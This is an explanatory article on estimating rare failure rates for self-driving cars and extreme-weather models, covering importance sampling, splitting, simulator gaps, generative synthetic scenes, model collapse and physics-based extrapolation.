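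Finally, the developer should check whether the model's uncertainty rises when it meets something unfamiliar. If it rises when the model meets the horse, the car can slow down even though it doesn't recognise the animal. If the model confidently predicts a clear road, the car has no reason to slow down. A useful measure, which Wessel and colleagues applied to heat records, is the share of withheld cases in which the real outcome fell outside the model's whole range of predictions. With a well-calibrated ensemble of 50 forecasts, the outcome should exceed all of them in about one case in 51 overall. The rate will be higher among extremes, even for a perfect ensemble, because selecting extreme outcomes favours cases in which the outcome exceeded the forecasts. The developer should therefore compare the rate with the control model's rate on the same cases. A much higher rate in the version without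 animals means that it fails without signalling its uncertainty.

Even a perfect result would be weak evidence of safety, because the sample size is the number of events, not the number of forecasts. For each training set, Sun and colleagues made 5,100 forecasts from each of two starting stages, but they tested only 20 storms. A model that caught all 20 could still miss up to 14% of such storms, at 95% confidence. The record studies have a similar weakness, since one heatwave can break records at thousands of neighbouring grid points. A few dozen withheld events can be enough to reveal a dangerous weakness, as they were for FourCastNet, but by the rule of three they are too few to establish the very low failure rates that a safety proof needs. Researchers can also withhold only events that have been recorded, so the test can't show how a model will behave in a kind of event that nobody has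 yet seen.

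## Sampling rare failures in a simulator

Withheld-event tests quickly run out of events, but a simulator can produce as many as computing time allows without anyone getting hurt. However, a faithful simulator produces failures as rarely as the world does, so nearly all the computation goes into runs without a failure.

Suppose each run fails with probability p. In n runs the expected number of failures is np, and when p is small the count has a standard deviation of about √(np). The relative error of the estimate is therefore

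√(np) / np = 1/√(np).

To bring this down to 10%, the tester needs np = 100, or n = 100/p. If p is one in a million, that means 100 million runs. (The 10% here is one standard error, so the estimate lands within 10% of the truth about two times in three. Landing there 95% of the time takes 384 million runs.)

If each run simulates 30 seconds of driving in real time, 100 million runs take a thousand processors about five weeks. The runs needed to estimate a failure rate of one in 100 million would take the same processors almost ten years, and the developer would have to start again after each software update.

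### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures common in the simulator and then corrects for having done so. Let P(x) be the probability of run x under normal conditions, and q(x) its probability under conditions that the tester has made more dangerous. The tester draws n runs from q and calculates

p ≈ (1/n) · Σ I(xᵢ) · P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where I(x) is 1 if the run ends in failure and 0 if it doesn't. The ratio P/q is the run's weight. If the altered conditions make a certain crash a thousand times more likely, each such crash counts as a thousandth of a crash.

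In a made-up example, a car crashes only when the vehicle ahead brakes hard and the vehicle behind is following too closely. Each event happens independently in one run in 1,000, so the crash probability is one in a million. The tester alters the simulator so that each event happens in half of all runs. A quarter of the runs now end in a crash, and to correct for this, each crash is given a weight of (0.001/0.5)², or 4 in a million. Three hundred runs should produce about 75 crashes, for an estimate of 75 × 0.000004 / 300, or one in a million. The relative error is √(3/n), which is 10% for n = 300, whereas the original simulator would need about 100 million runs to reach the same accuracy.

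The ideal q would draw only failures, in proportion to how often they really occur. Every weight would then equal p, and a single run would give the exact answer. But constructing that q requires already knowing p and where all the failures are.

The made-up case was easy because the tester altered only two things. A simulated driver may make ten decisions a second, or 300 in a 30-second run, and the run's weight is the product of 300 ratios. If altering each decision raises the average squared weight by 5%, altering all of them raises it by a factor of 1.05³⁰⁰, or more than 2 million. The estimate then depends almost entirely on a few runs with very large weights. Liu and Feng report that importance sampling can become severely inefficient in complex scenes for similar reasons, and that many methods have therefore handled only short scenes with few road users.

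### Training traffic to cause crashes

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) is the best-known attempt to get past that limit. Its method leaves almost all the simulated traffic driving naturally. At selected moments, a neural network sets the probability that the one vehicle best placed to cause trouble makes a hostile manoeuvre, such as cutting in. Most of the ratios in the product are therefore exactly 1, so the weights stay manageable.

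The curse of rarity makes that network hard to train. Feng and colleagues' remedy, dense reinforcement learning, discards every moment that a danger measure rates as harmless and links the remaining moments. This is the critical-only estimate in Liu and Feng's variance theorem. In a preliminary experiment, the network controlled the eight vehicles nearest the test car and earned a reward for each crash. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress, but the dense version, which discarded 99.3% of the time steps, learned to cause crashes. In one crash, a vehicle cut in from the right, a second changed lanes from behind on the left, and a third accelerated, so that the three boxed the car in.

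Finding crashes is easier than estimating how often they happen. To estimate their frequency, Feng and colleagues penalise the network for every crash, and the penalty grows with the crash's weight. A large weight means that the network produces that crash too rarely compared with normal traffic, so the penalty trains the network to produce the most likely crashes most often.

They measured efficiency by counting the tests needed to estimate a crash rate to within 30%:

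| Setting | Plain testing | With trained traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car, 4 km highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car, urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

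On the tracks, a real Lincoln running the open-source driving system Autoware reacted to virtual vehicles. The figures for plain testing must have been calculated, since nobody could run 25 million tests on a track.

The two-lane highway gives the best check on accuracy because Feng and colleagues also ran 234 million plain simulations of it, which had a crash rate of 1.58 in 10 million. With the trained traffic, the car crashed in about one run in 300. After weighting, which counted the average crash as about one twenty-thousandth of a crash, the two estimates agreed. This is good evidence that the method works, but the plain runs contained only about 37 crashes. A failure that caused 5% of all crashes would have accounted for about two of them, too few to show that the trained traffic had missed it.

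The tests also varied only the road layout and the manoeuvres of other vehicles. Feng and colleagues say an ideal test would include all operating conditions, and they suggest adding other conditions, such as weather, later. An error like failing to detect a child in a yellow raincoat could not appear in these results, however many tests they ran.

The university's publicity has been less precise than the paper. Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* reported a 99.99% reduction in test miles, a factor of 10,000, but its headline gave a factor of one thousand. Its 2026 article on the group's newer work gives 99.9%, which matches the earlier headline and most of the simulations.

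### Learning from near misses

The newer work uses dangerous simulated situations to train a car as well as to test it. In Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars*, Henry Liu describes a "seesaw problem" in which engineers train the car on variations of one failure, then later discover another side of the same failure or a completely new one. His group trains on near misses as well as crashes. Near misses occur a thousand times as often as crashes in simulated testing.

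Near misses could help because they supply far more examples than crashes do, and they show the car getting out of danger, whereas a crash mainly shows it what to avoid. But the car can't learn from them about hazards it never detects. For example, a log of hard braking leaves out the pedestrians the car didn't see.

Michigan Engineering reports a 90% improvement in the car's "safety performance" at Mcity, the university's test facility, though a photo caption in the same account says "up to 90%". The figure is hard to interpret because neither this account nor a second one from the university, the Center for Connected and Automated Transportation's *Self-driving cars*, defines the measure or the baseline.

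A drop in crashes on deliberately dangerous tests may not match the drop on ordinary roads. Suppose cut-ins cause 90% of crashes in the tests but 10% of crashes in normal traffic. A car that learned to handle every cut-in would crash 90% less often in the tests but only 10% less often on the road. Weighting the test crashes would correct for this, but it is unclear from the accounts whether the reported 90% drop is weighted.

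### Splitting

Importance sampling changes how the simulated world behaves. Splitting methods leave its behaviour unchanged, but stop runs that aren't moving towards failure and copy those that are.

Suppose a car's distance from the nearest obstacle must fall below five thresholds before a collision, which counts as the sixth. One run in ten crosses the first, and one in ten of the runs that reach each threshold crosses the next, so the collision probability is one in a million. The tester starts 5,400 runs. About 540 cross the first threshold, and the tester makes ten copies of each, starting from the moment of crossing. About a tenth of these copies reach the second threshold, and the tester copies those the same way. The product of the six measured fractions estimates the collision probability. In the ideal case, where all runs at a threshold are equally likely to continue, the relative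 variance is 6 × 9/5,400, so the relative error is 10%. The procedure takes about 32,000 partial runs.

The copies must diverge, or they would all end the same way. Random events in a simulator make them diverge, but in a deterministic simulator the tester has to change each copy slightly.

Splitting depends on a good score for how close each run is to failure. Distance from the nearest obstacle works poorly when a pedestrian is hidden behind a van. The road looks clear until the last second, so the algorithm tends to discard the run well before the pedestrian steps out.

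### Steering a climate model with a learned one

Weather researchers face this problem with heat waves. They usually use the current temperature as the score, which works for a whole hot season because a hot June makes a hot summer more likely. But the current temperature does little to predict a one-week heat wave a month ahead, which may depend on a high-pressure system that has not formed yet.

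Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, used a learned model to compute the score. They trained a neural network on 100 simulated years from PlaSim, a fairly simple physical model of the global climate, and then started 400 slightly different PlaSim runs on 2 July. Every five days, the network made 100 quick forecasts from the current state of each run, and the average forecast temperature for the week beginning 1 August became the run's score. The algorithm tended to copy runs with high scores and drop those with low scores. It skipped selection in the early rounds so that the runs could diverge, and it gave each run a weight to undo the effect of selection.

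Because PlaSim is cheap to run, they could check the answers against 50,000 ordinary runs. They did this for heat waves over France and the American Midwest:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| 400 ordinary PlaSim runs | Accurate up to about a once-in-50-years heat wave |
| 400 runs, splitting on current temperature | Levels off beyond about once in 100 years |
| 400 runs, splitting on the network's forecasts | Accurate up to once in 50,000 years |
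| 50,000 runs of the network alone | Wrong even for once-in-a-decade heat waves |
| Extreme value theory fitted to 400 runs | True value within the error range, but a range up to four times as wide |

For once-in-10,000-year heat waves, the forecast-guided method was typically more than 100 times as efficient as ordinary runs. The exception was the precision of the estimates for France, where the gain peaked at 25 times and fell to about 10 times for the rarest events, probably because of sampling error.

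Lancelin and colleagues found that the network's temperatures had the wrong average and spread when it ran on its own, and that one correct estimate, for a French heat wave expected about once in 2,000 years, was an accident. Yet the combination with PlaSim succeeded, because the network could still rank PlaSim runs by how promising they were. PlaSim calculated every heat wave that entered the final count, so errors in the network's forecasts mostly wasted computation instead of changing the answer. A learned model that is too unreliable to predict extremes can therefore still be very useful for finding them, provided that a more reliable method is used to count them.

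### Failures the sampler never finds

When splitting used current temperature as its score, the estimates flattened out and suggested an upper limit on heat waves that does not exist in PlaSim. This error would worry anyone using these methods for safety. Lancelin and colleagues explain that the score missed important paths to extreme heat.

Feng and colleagues had a similar problem with a variant of their method in which the network learned only from situations it had produced itself. The car crashed more often as training went on, which looked like progress, but the weighted crash rate came out too low. One likely reason is that the network incurs no penalty for crashes it never produces, so training does not correct the omission. Their final method avoids this by collecting training data with a separate, fixed rule that keeps exploring.

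Both methods are unbiased in theory. For importance sampling, Feng and colleagues require q(x) to be above zero wherever a real failure is possible. But a sampler can meet this condition and still give a badly wrong estimate in practice. Suppose a car crashes because of cut-ins in one run in a million and because of hidden pedestrians in nine runs in a million. The tester builds a sampler around cut-ins, which produces a cut-in crash in a quarter of its runs and a pedestrian crash in one run in a billion.

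After 10,000 runs, the tester will almost certainly have seen about 2,500 cut-in crashes and no pedestrian crashes. The estimated crash rate will be one in a million, with a standard error of about 2%, but the true rate is ten times higher. Averaged over many experiments, pedestrian crashes would make up the difference, because each run has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing one and each carries a weight of 9,000, which together add nine in a million to the estimate. But only about one experiment in 100,000 would contain such a crash, and the estimated crash rate in that experiment would jump to about 90%.

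The error bar does not reveal the problem because the tester calculates it only from the runs that occurred. More runs from the same sampler make it narrower without moving it closer to the true value. In the two studies, the researchers noticed the problem because they could compare their results with an enormous number of plain runs, which developers use these methods to avoid.

Including some plain runs, drawn from the unaltered simulator, is a sensible precaution. If they make up a tenth of the total, no weight can exceed 10, and any unexpected kind of crash has a chance to appear. If m plain runs contain no failure outside the known kinds, the rule of three puts the combined probability of all other kinds below 3/m, at 95% confidence. Showing that the missed kinds have a combined probability below one in 100 million therefore takes 300 million plain runs without such a failure.

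A different sampling method can't reduce the number of simulator runs needed to find failures without extra assumptions. Probabilities add up to one, so making some situations more likely makes others less likely. If the failures could be anywhere, they could be in the situations that are now sampled less often.

The extra assumption can be about the shape of the failure region. Suppose engineers know that if a car survives a certain combination of gap and closing speed, it will also survive any larger gap at any lower closing speed. Each safe run then shows that all milder combinations are safe too. Every crash must fall among the remaining combinations, so their total probability is an upper limit on the crash rate. If they come up in 3 of every million runs, the crash rate is at most 3 in a million, and lower if some of them are harmless. Importance sampling can estimate that total efficiently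 because the tester knows which combinations remain.

Feng and colleagues' measure of danger also errs on the safe side. They describe it as an outer approximation of the crash rate over the next second or so, meant to mark too many moments as dangerous rather than too few. Such a bound is only as reliable as the knowledge used to build it. Braking distance increases steadily with speed, so it is reasonable to assume that brakes behave predictably between tested speeds. A similar assumption is much less reasonable for a learned detector, which could see a pedestrian at 30 metres and at 10 but miss the same person at 20.

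Testers often choose dangerous situations by working out where a simplified model of the car, called a surrogate, would crash. This can also miss failures, because the real car may behave differently from the surrogate. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) uses dense reinforcement learning to find the critical situations in which the two perform most differently, and adjusts the tests accordingly. This should help when a car has unusual weaknesses, but the method can learn only from situations that the tests reach.

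### The simulator gap

Even a perfect sampler only measures the failure rate in the simulator. Liu and Feng warn that inaccurate simulated behaviour can make a car look safer or more dangerous than it is. They add that models of other road users have to be accurate in rare events, where data are scarce. Testing a real car on a track, as Feng and colleagues did, removes errors in the simulated brakes and steering, but the surrounding traffic still comes from a model. Some simulators are now generative models, like the one in *World Engine* (2026), which synthesises dangerous interactions for training driving models.

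Mathematicians measure the difference between two probability distributions by their total variation distance, d. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two assign to any event. For every event A, therefore,

|P_real(A) − P_sim(A)| ≤ d.

The simulated and real crash rates can differ by at most d, the largest difference between the simulated and real probabilities of any event. Without more information, no tighter limit is available, because the crash might be the event with the largest difference. Even if the simulated crash rate were zero, the real one could be as high as d. A developer who relied on this limit to support a claim that a car crashes in fewer than one run in 100 million would have to show that d is below one in 100 million. Errors also add up over a run, as in Dalrymple and colleagues' bound, so an error of one in 30 billion at each of 300 decisions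 would total one in 100 million.

No realistic amount of data can show that d is that small. By the rule of three, a developer would need 300 million real runs without a hazard to rule out that it occurs in one real run in 100 million, even if it never occurs in the simulator. If those runs were also free of crashes, they would support the safety claim directly, without a simulator.

The data would also have to rule out differences that nobody has thought to look for. For example, a simulator might only replay scenes from a library of a billion recordings. Real traffic never repeats exactly, so the probability that a scene is in the library is one in the simulator and zero on the road, which makes d equal to 1, its maximum. Yet a thousand scenes from the simulator would almost certainly contain no repeats, so a tester could not tell them from a thousand new scenes from the road.

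Even one of the closest measured matches between a simulator and real traffic is too imprecise to support claims about very rare failures. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* presents NeuralNDE, a learned traffic simulator, and compares it with a real roundabout. The simulated crash rate was 1.25 per 10,000 km and the real rate was 1.21, a difference of about 3%. The mix of crash types and severities also resembled police reports from 2016 to 2020. But the difference of 0.04 crashes per 10,000 km equals 4 per million km, which is 400 times too large to support a claim of one per 100 million km.

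### Bounding the ratio instead

The total variation distance is a harsh standard because it counts every difference, including ones that have nothing to do with safety. A simulator with the wrong clouds could have a d close to 1 and still predict crashes well. A weaker condition looks only at F, the set of runs that end in failure. If no run in F is more than C times as likely in reality as in the simulator, then

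P_real(F) ≤ C · P_sim(F).

If C, the bound on the ratio of real to simulated probability, is 10 and the simulated failure rate is one in a billion, the real rate is at most one in 100 million. The simulator can underestimate how often crashes happen by up to a factor of ten and still support that claim. In effect, this treats the simulator as a sampler for the real world, with the ratio of real to simulated probability serving as the importance weight. Nobody can calculate that ratio, so someone has to bound it from evidence.

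Part of that evidence can come from events that are much more common than crashes. Suppose a crash requires a pedestrian hidden behind a van to step onto a wet road just as the car arrives. A developer can record how often pedestrians stand behind vans, how often those pedestrians step out, and how often the road is wet when they do. If the simulator understates each of these frequencies by at most a factor of two, it understates the combination by at most a factor of eight. The developer has to measure each condition given the ones before it, because people may step out less carefully in the rain. The events just before a crash are the hardest to measure, because few recordings show what a pedestrian does in the final half second, which may decide whether the car hits them.

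NeuralNDE's match is more useful here than it was for d. At that roundabout, the ratio of the real crash rate to the simulated one was about 0.97 for all crashes combined. The ratio could be much larger for a rare and deadly kind of crash that contributes little to the total, so a developer would need separate evidence for that kind.

The condition breaks down completely for failures that the simulator cannot produce, because their simulated probability is zero and no finite C is large enough. They need a term of their own:

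P_real(F) ≤ C · P_sim(F) + P_real(failures the simulator cannot produce).

Simulation can't estimate the second term, however many runs the developer does. The San Francisco power cut in December 2025 falls under that term for any simulator that models one car at a time. Such a simulator could include dead traffic lights and a remote assistant who always answers promptly, but it couldn't produce the backlog that formed when a whole fleet requested assistance at once.

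## Making synthetic rare events with generative models

A conventional simulator contains only the hazards that engineers built into it. A generative model learns from recordings to produce new examples that resemble them, so it might produce hazards that nobody programmed, such as a tornado crossing a motorway. But rare events are as rare in its output as in its training data unless the developer steers it towards them.

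One way to generate rare events is to condition the model on a label. Each training example carries a label c, such as a storm's duration and peak rainfall, and the model learns the distribution of examples given the label, p(x | c). The user then requests examples with a label that is rare in the data. Many of these generators are diffusion models, in which a network learns to remove random noise added to real examples. To generate a new example, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in steps, guided by the label.

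Developers can also create a rare event by editing a recording. *M4World* (2026), which presents a generator of driving video, replaces a bus in a single front-camera image with a lorry carrying large trees. The generator then fills in the other cameras' views and the seconds that follow. Developers can also search for rare events by adjusting the starting state of a forecast until it ends in a disaster.

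Each method lets the user choose how often severe events appear. For example, a generator given the label "extreme" for every sample produces only extreme events, however rare they are in reality.

### Storms on request

*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, by Tsao, Chaney and colleagues, describes StormGen, a diffusion model trained on ten years of hourly rainfall over southeast Texas. The model is conditioned on a storm's opening hours and a short description of the storm wanted. It generates all the remaining hours together, so errors don't build up from one hour to the next.

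Tsao and colleagues generated 32 storms for each of the 96 extreme storm windows they had withheld from training. For a typical withheld storm, 11 of the 32 (34.4%) came within a factor of 1.25 of both its duration and its peak. If the real storm lasted 40 hours and peaked at 50 mm an hour, a match would last 32 to 50 hours and peak at 40 to 62.5 mm an hour. The share of matches was not systematically lower for more severe storms.

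This looks like the opposite of what Sun and colleagues found when they removed strong cyclones from FourCastNet's training data, but StormGen had an easier task. FourCastNet had to predict from the weather whether a storm would become extreme. StormGen received the withheld storm's real opening rainfall and a description drawn from the training data, which left out that storm's own duration and intensity but still specified an extreme storm. The test therefore shows that StormGen can produce a plausible extreme storm on request, but not that it can recognise when one is coming.

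Some withheld storms may also have had a duration and a peak that each appeared in the training data, but not in the same storm. Without a matched control model trained on all the storms, it is hard to say how much withholding some of them hurt performance.

Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Houston in 2017, was among the withheld storms. StormGen generated 64 continuations from one hour of rain near landfall. They lasted 32 to 96 hours, compared with 71 hours in the available record of Harvey, and delivered rain in repeated bursts, as Harvey did. Over two watersheds north of downtown Houston, the median continuation produced 268 mm of rain in the first 24 hours, 60% more than the 168 mm in the reference data. The abstract's claim that the model successfully reconstructed Harvey's catchment totals is generous given this gap, although the reference value lay within the range of the continuations.

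Tsao and colleagues acknowledge that StormGen's storms tend to be too long and too wet, and they say the storms need calibration before anyone uses them to estimate how often a given flood occurs. In a separate test on the most severe 2% of reference storms, StormGen's catalogue contained a close match for 45%, compared with 33% for an equally large catalogue of observed storms. The confidence intervals overlap, so the two are best regarded as equal, which is still impressive for a model trained on 268 storms. An older method, which moves recorded storms to new places, produced close matches for 3%.

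The paper's evidence that generated storms improve flood planning is weaker. Its introduction says that adding them to a catalogue of 12 recorded storms raised coverage of withheld flood patterns from 60% to 76%. A later section gives the increase as 72.4% to 96.6%, and says the added storms were altered recordings used in place of StormGen's output, so neither pair of figures measures how much StormGen itself would improve coverage.

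### Searching for a storm like Sandy

Hurricane Sandy turned west into the US East Coast in 2012, a path that no other hurricane on record has taken. In 2022, Hurricane Fiona followed the usual route north to Nova Scotia. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) looked for a small change to the weather two days earlier that would have turned Fiona into a storm like Sandy.

They used NeuralGCM, a weather model that solves physical equations on a coarse grid and adds learned corrections. It is differentiable, which means that a computer can calculate how the forecast would respond to a small change in any starting value. Training relies on the same kind of calculation, but here the model's parameters stay fixed, and each step adjusts the starting weather to reduce

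J = (h − g)² + α · (mean squared change to the starting weather) + (penalty for abrupt changes in the first hour).

Here h is the height at which the forecast air pressure near Sandy's landfall point equals 1,000 hPa. It is low when a deep storm sits there, and g is a very low target for h. A larger α keeps the starting weather closer to what occurred.

After 1,000 steps, the forecast storm turned west, and its central pressure reached 919 hPa, compared with 976 hPa in the unaltered forecast and 940 hPa for Sandy. The same procedure turned four other hurricanes into Sandy-like storms with central pressures of 922 to 936 hPa. Most of the effect on Fiona came from changes to the surrounding weather, particularly to a trough in the jet stream that merged with the hurricane. Altering only the hurricane left its path largely unchanged.

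The 919 hPa figure depends on α, which Hakim and Agrawal describe as an arbitrary choice, so it is not a natural limit. The storm reached only 940 hPa with α five times as large, and 896 hPa with α at zero.

A search like this can also exploit the model's mistakes, because it accepts any starting state that produces a deep storm, even if the model's forecast from that state is wrong. Two finer versions of NeuralGCM, whose learned parts were trained separately, gave 927 and 929 hPa from the same starting state, which is reassuring. But the search model's grid is too coarse to represent a hurricane's core. Its unaltered forecast put Fiona's pressure at 976 to 990 hPa, but the real value was 930 to 935. Hakim and Agrawal call this a major weakness and don't know how it affects their results.

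The researchers also can't say how probable the storm is. When they made 1,000 random changes of similar average size to Fiona's starting temperatures, none produced anything like it. By the rule of three, such changes would produce it less than about three times in 1,000, but the true rate could be one in 1,000 or one in a trillion. Importance weights can't supply the probability either, because the search doesn't draw from a known distribution.

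Observations give a rough clue to how likely the storm is. At one point the trough was −22°C, slightly colder than the record of −21°C for that date and hour at a Virginia weather station with data since 1963. Hakim and Agrawal suggest estimating how often such a trough coincides with a hurricane, as a first step toward estimating the storm's probability.

### Driving scenes that fleets have rarely met

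Waymo (2026) describes a driving simulator built on Genie 3, a general video model from Google DeepMind. Genie 3 was trained on a very large and varied set of videos, and Waymo trained it further to also generate readings from lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance. Engineers can change how the simulated car drives, rearrange the road and traffic, or describe a scene in words. Example scenes include a tornado, an elephant, a pedestrian dressed as a T. rex, and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. The simulator can also convert dashcam video into what a Waymo car's sensors would record, which Waymo considers the most realistic method because it starts from actual footage. Waymo gives no figures on whether the simulator reduces failures.

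About two months after that announcement, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), published by the US road-safety regulator, the car detected the water and drove on at reduced speed. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, it restricted where and when they drive, using weather-related controls and map changes.

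The recall report doesn't mention simulation, so it isn't evidence that generated floods are useless. But the car had detected the water and mistakenly kept going. A generated scene of a flooded cul-de-sac might not reveal that mistake, because the fault concerned faster roads. Even with a generator that can produce floods, engineers still have to think of the right one. Some failures also recur in situations that aren't especially rare. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that Waymo had recalled its cars earlier in 2026 for entering freeway construction zones.

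NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026) presents a family of world models and a dataset of rare driving scenes made with a conventional simulator. A language model turns a written prompt into a scene, and the simulator renders many variations of it. The categories include emergency vehicles, sudden cut-ins and pedestrians who cross in unusual ways. People chose these categories, so the dataset reflects the hazards they had already thought of.

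### Whether training on generated scenes helps

Seen from behind, a lorry carrying trees is almost entirely hidden by branches, and fewer than five clips of one turned up in hundreds of thousands of hours of driving. *M4World* adapted its generator to a few rare clips, produced 500 synthetic ones, and added them to 50,000 real clips of general driving. A detector trained on the real clips alone found 1.0% of the 99 marked outlines of such lorries in a test set. Adding the synthetic clips raised this to 69.7% and barely changed the detector's performance on ordinary objects.

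The gain is large, but it may have been measured on very few lorries. If the test footage is real, the 99 outlines probably come from the same handful of clips, and some of those clips may also have been used to adapt the generator. The test would then partly measure how well the system had learned those particular lorries. A third detector, trained on the few real clips repeated many times, would have shown how much the generated variety added.

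Synthetic clips can also replace some real ones, but with diminishing returns. *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (2025), another NVIDIA project, measured how closely a model could predict a car's path. The model reached the same accuracy with 60,000 real clips, with 50,000 real and 25,000 synthetic clips, or with 39,000 real and 117,000 synthetic clips. The first 25,000 synthetic clips replaced 10,000 real ones, and the next 92,000 replaced only 11,000 more.

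Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLongTail*, start from real rare events, such as those in dashcam videos, and generate only the views that the missing side and rear cameras would have recorded. They then trained Alpamayo R1, an NVIDIA driving model, on different sets of data and tested it in simulated rare events:

| Additional training data | Collision rate | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
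| None | 58.8% | 0.534 |
| 10,000 randomly chosen trajectories | 11.1% | 0.716 |
| The same, plus rare events from real cameras | 0% | 0.764 |
| The same, plus rare events with generated side views | 0% | 0.748 |

The generated views were almost as useful as real ones, so cheap dashcam video could be used instead of recordings from a fully equipped test car. But most of the fall in collisions came from the random trajectories, which were not specially selected for rare events. The percentages look like fractions of 18 cases, so 11.1% would be two collisions. A fall from two to none could easily be chance, and no collisions in 18 cases is compatible with a true collision rate of up to 15%. When the researchers added generated views from Waymo's recordings, the collision rate rose to 5.6%, or one case in 18. They attribute a decline in performance at complex intersections to a mismatch between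 Waymo's scenes and the test scenes.

*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) builds a driving model on a generative simulator. In 574 reconstructed scenes, this model collided 4.2% of the time, compared with 6.9% for the newer Alpamayo 1.5. Most of the difference was in rear collisions (3.0% versus 5.3%), while front collisions differed only slightly (0.9% versus 1.0%).

All four studies come from the systems' own developers, and none measures failures on real roads. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* warns that a generator steered towards danger may produce implausible scenes or repeat a narrow set of them, so better results on synthetic scenes may not mean less risk in traffic. It adds that the field has no standard way to measure how synthetic data affect safety. The evidence supports using generated scenes to fix a known weakness, but it is too limited to estimate how many real crashes they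 prevent.

### The information argument

Suppose a river has flooded three times in ten years, and a generator trained on that record produces 10,000 years of synthetic weather with 3,000 floods. The estimated rate is 0.3 floods a year, with an apparent standard error of about 0.005. But that estimate still rests on three real floods, which are consistent with any true rate from about 0.06 to 0.88 a year. If the recorded decade was unusually dry, the synthetic weather will be too dry as well.

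Information theory gives a general version of this. Let θ be the true frequency of an event, D everything that went into the generator, and G its output. If G depends on θ only through D, then

I(θ; G) ≤ I(θ; D),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. This is called the data processing inequality. Someone who already has D, and can analyse it fully, learns nothing more about θ from G.

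Tsao and colleagues apply this principle to the older method of moving recorded storms. They ran 100 simulations of 1,000 years each, using 366 storms from 18 years of rainfall data. They state that the simulated years do not extend the 18 years of observation, and they also want users to count StormGen's storms as scenarios, not as years of record.

D includes more than the local record. A generator pretrained on internet video can draw on real information that no driving log contains, such as how an elephant walks or how flood water reflects headlights. But video is a poor guide to how often such things occur, because people tend to film and share unusual events. D also includes the designers' assumptions, which can be wrong.

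A generator can also combine things that were only recorded separately. Suppose that one mile in ten is wet and one in 10 million has a lorry carrying trees, but no recording shows both. A generator can produce video of the lorry in the rain, and a detector may need such examples in its training data. The combination would occur once in 100 million miles if the two were independent, and less often if hauliers avoid working in the rain, but generated video cannot show which is true.

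Synthetic data can still be useful for training despite the inequality, because a learning program rarely extracts everything its data contain. Generated examples can present the same information in a form the program learns from more easily, much as dense reinforcement learning does by discarding harmless moments. This may be why 500 synthetic clips helped the lorry detector so much.

### Losing the tail through repeated training

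The risk of losing rare events grows when developers train a generator on the output of an earlier one. Suppose one driving clip in 10,000 shows a horse on the road, and a developer trains a generator on 10,000 random clips. There is a 37% chance that none of them shows a horse. If none does, and the generator exactly reproduces the frequencies in its training data, it will never show a horse, and neither will any successor trained only on its output.

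If each generation trains on 10,000 clips from the one before, the tenth set of clips contains no horses in 84% of cases. In the other 16%, horses are on average about six times too common. Something in 10% of the original clips would still appear in roughly 8% to 12% of the tenth set. Losing the horses would barely change an average score. Real generators don't copy frequencies exactly, so they may produce some cases missing from their training clips, by generalising, or lose others that were present.

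Shumailov and colleagues (2024) made this problem widely known in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They found that models lose the tails of the original distribution first and later converge on output with little variety. Their language models deteriorated much less when each generation's training set kept 10% of the original data.

Later work has focused on such mixtures. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) found in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that error keeps growing when synthetic data replace the real data, but stays bounded when developers add synthetic data to the real data. However, *Strong Model Collapse*, by Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), found that in its mathematical setting, even a small share of synthetic data can stop larger training sets from improving a model.

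These studies mostly measure average error, so they don't show that rare cases are preserved. In the horse example, keeping the original clips ensures that any horses in them stay in the training data. If the original clips contain no horses, mixing them back in cannot help, and the developer needs new recordings or another source that includes horses.

### Finding faults and estimating failure rates

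Suppose a developer generates 10,000 scenes of flooded roads and the car drives into deep water in 200 of them. Engineers can examine those 200 scenes, discard any in which the water behaves impossibly, and stage some of the others on a test track. If the car also fails on the track, the fault is real, and they can fix it without knowing how often such a flood occurs.

Suppose the car, after retraining, passes 10,000 new scenes from the same generator. By the rule of three, its failure rate is below 3 in 10,000 for floods from that generator. The car may have learned to recognise the way this generator renders water, so the developer should also test it on real footage, or at least on scenes from a generator that wasn't used in training.

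To turn the result into a failure rate on the road, the developer needs to know how often the cars meet floods and how much more common the dangerous kinds are in reality than in the generator's output. The second quantity is the ratio that limits the simulator gap. Weather records and the fleet's logs can help estimate both, but they contain few examples of the rarest floods, which is why the developer used a generator.

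## Building physical laws into the model

A generator trained on past records learns little about conditions missing from those records. Physical laws rest on other evidence, so building them into the model can sometimes make up for the missing data.

The distance a car needs to stop is a simple example. A moving car has energy ½mv², where m is its mass and v its speed, and it stops once friction has absorbed all of that energy. On a level road, friction can push back with a force of at most μmg. Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, and μ, the friction coefficient, measures how well the tyres grip. Over a distance d, this force absorbs energy μmgd. Setting the two energies equal gives

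d = v² / (2μg).

Suppose a developer has measured a car's braking distance on dry asphalt with a friction coefficient of 0.7, and it took 14 m to stop from 50 km/h and 56 m from 100 km/h. By the physical law, doubling the speed quadruples the distance, so the car would need about 225 m to stop from 200 km/h. A straight line through the two measurements gives 140 m. A driver who relied on the straight-line estimate and braked 140 m before a stationary lorry would hit it at about 122 km/h.

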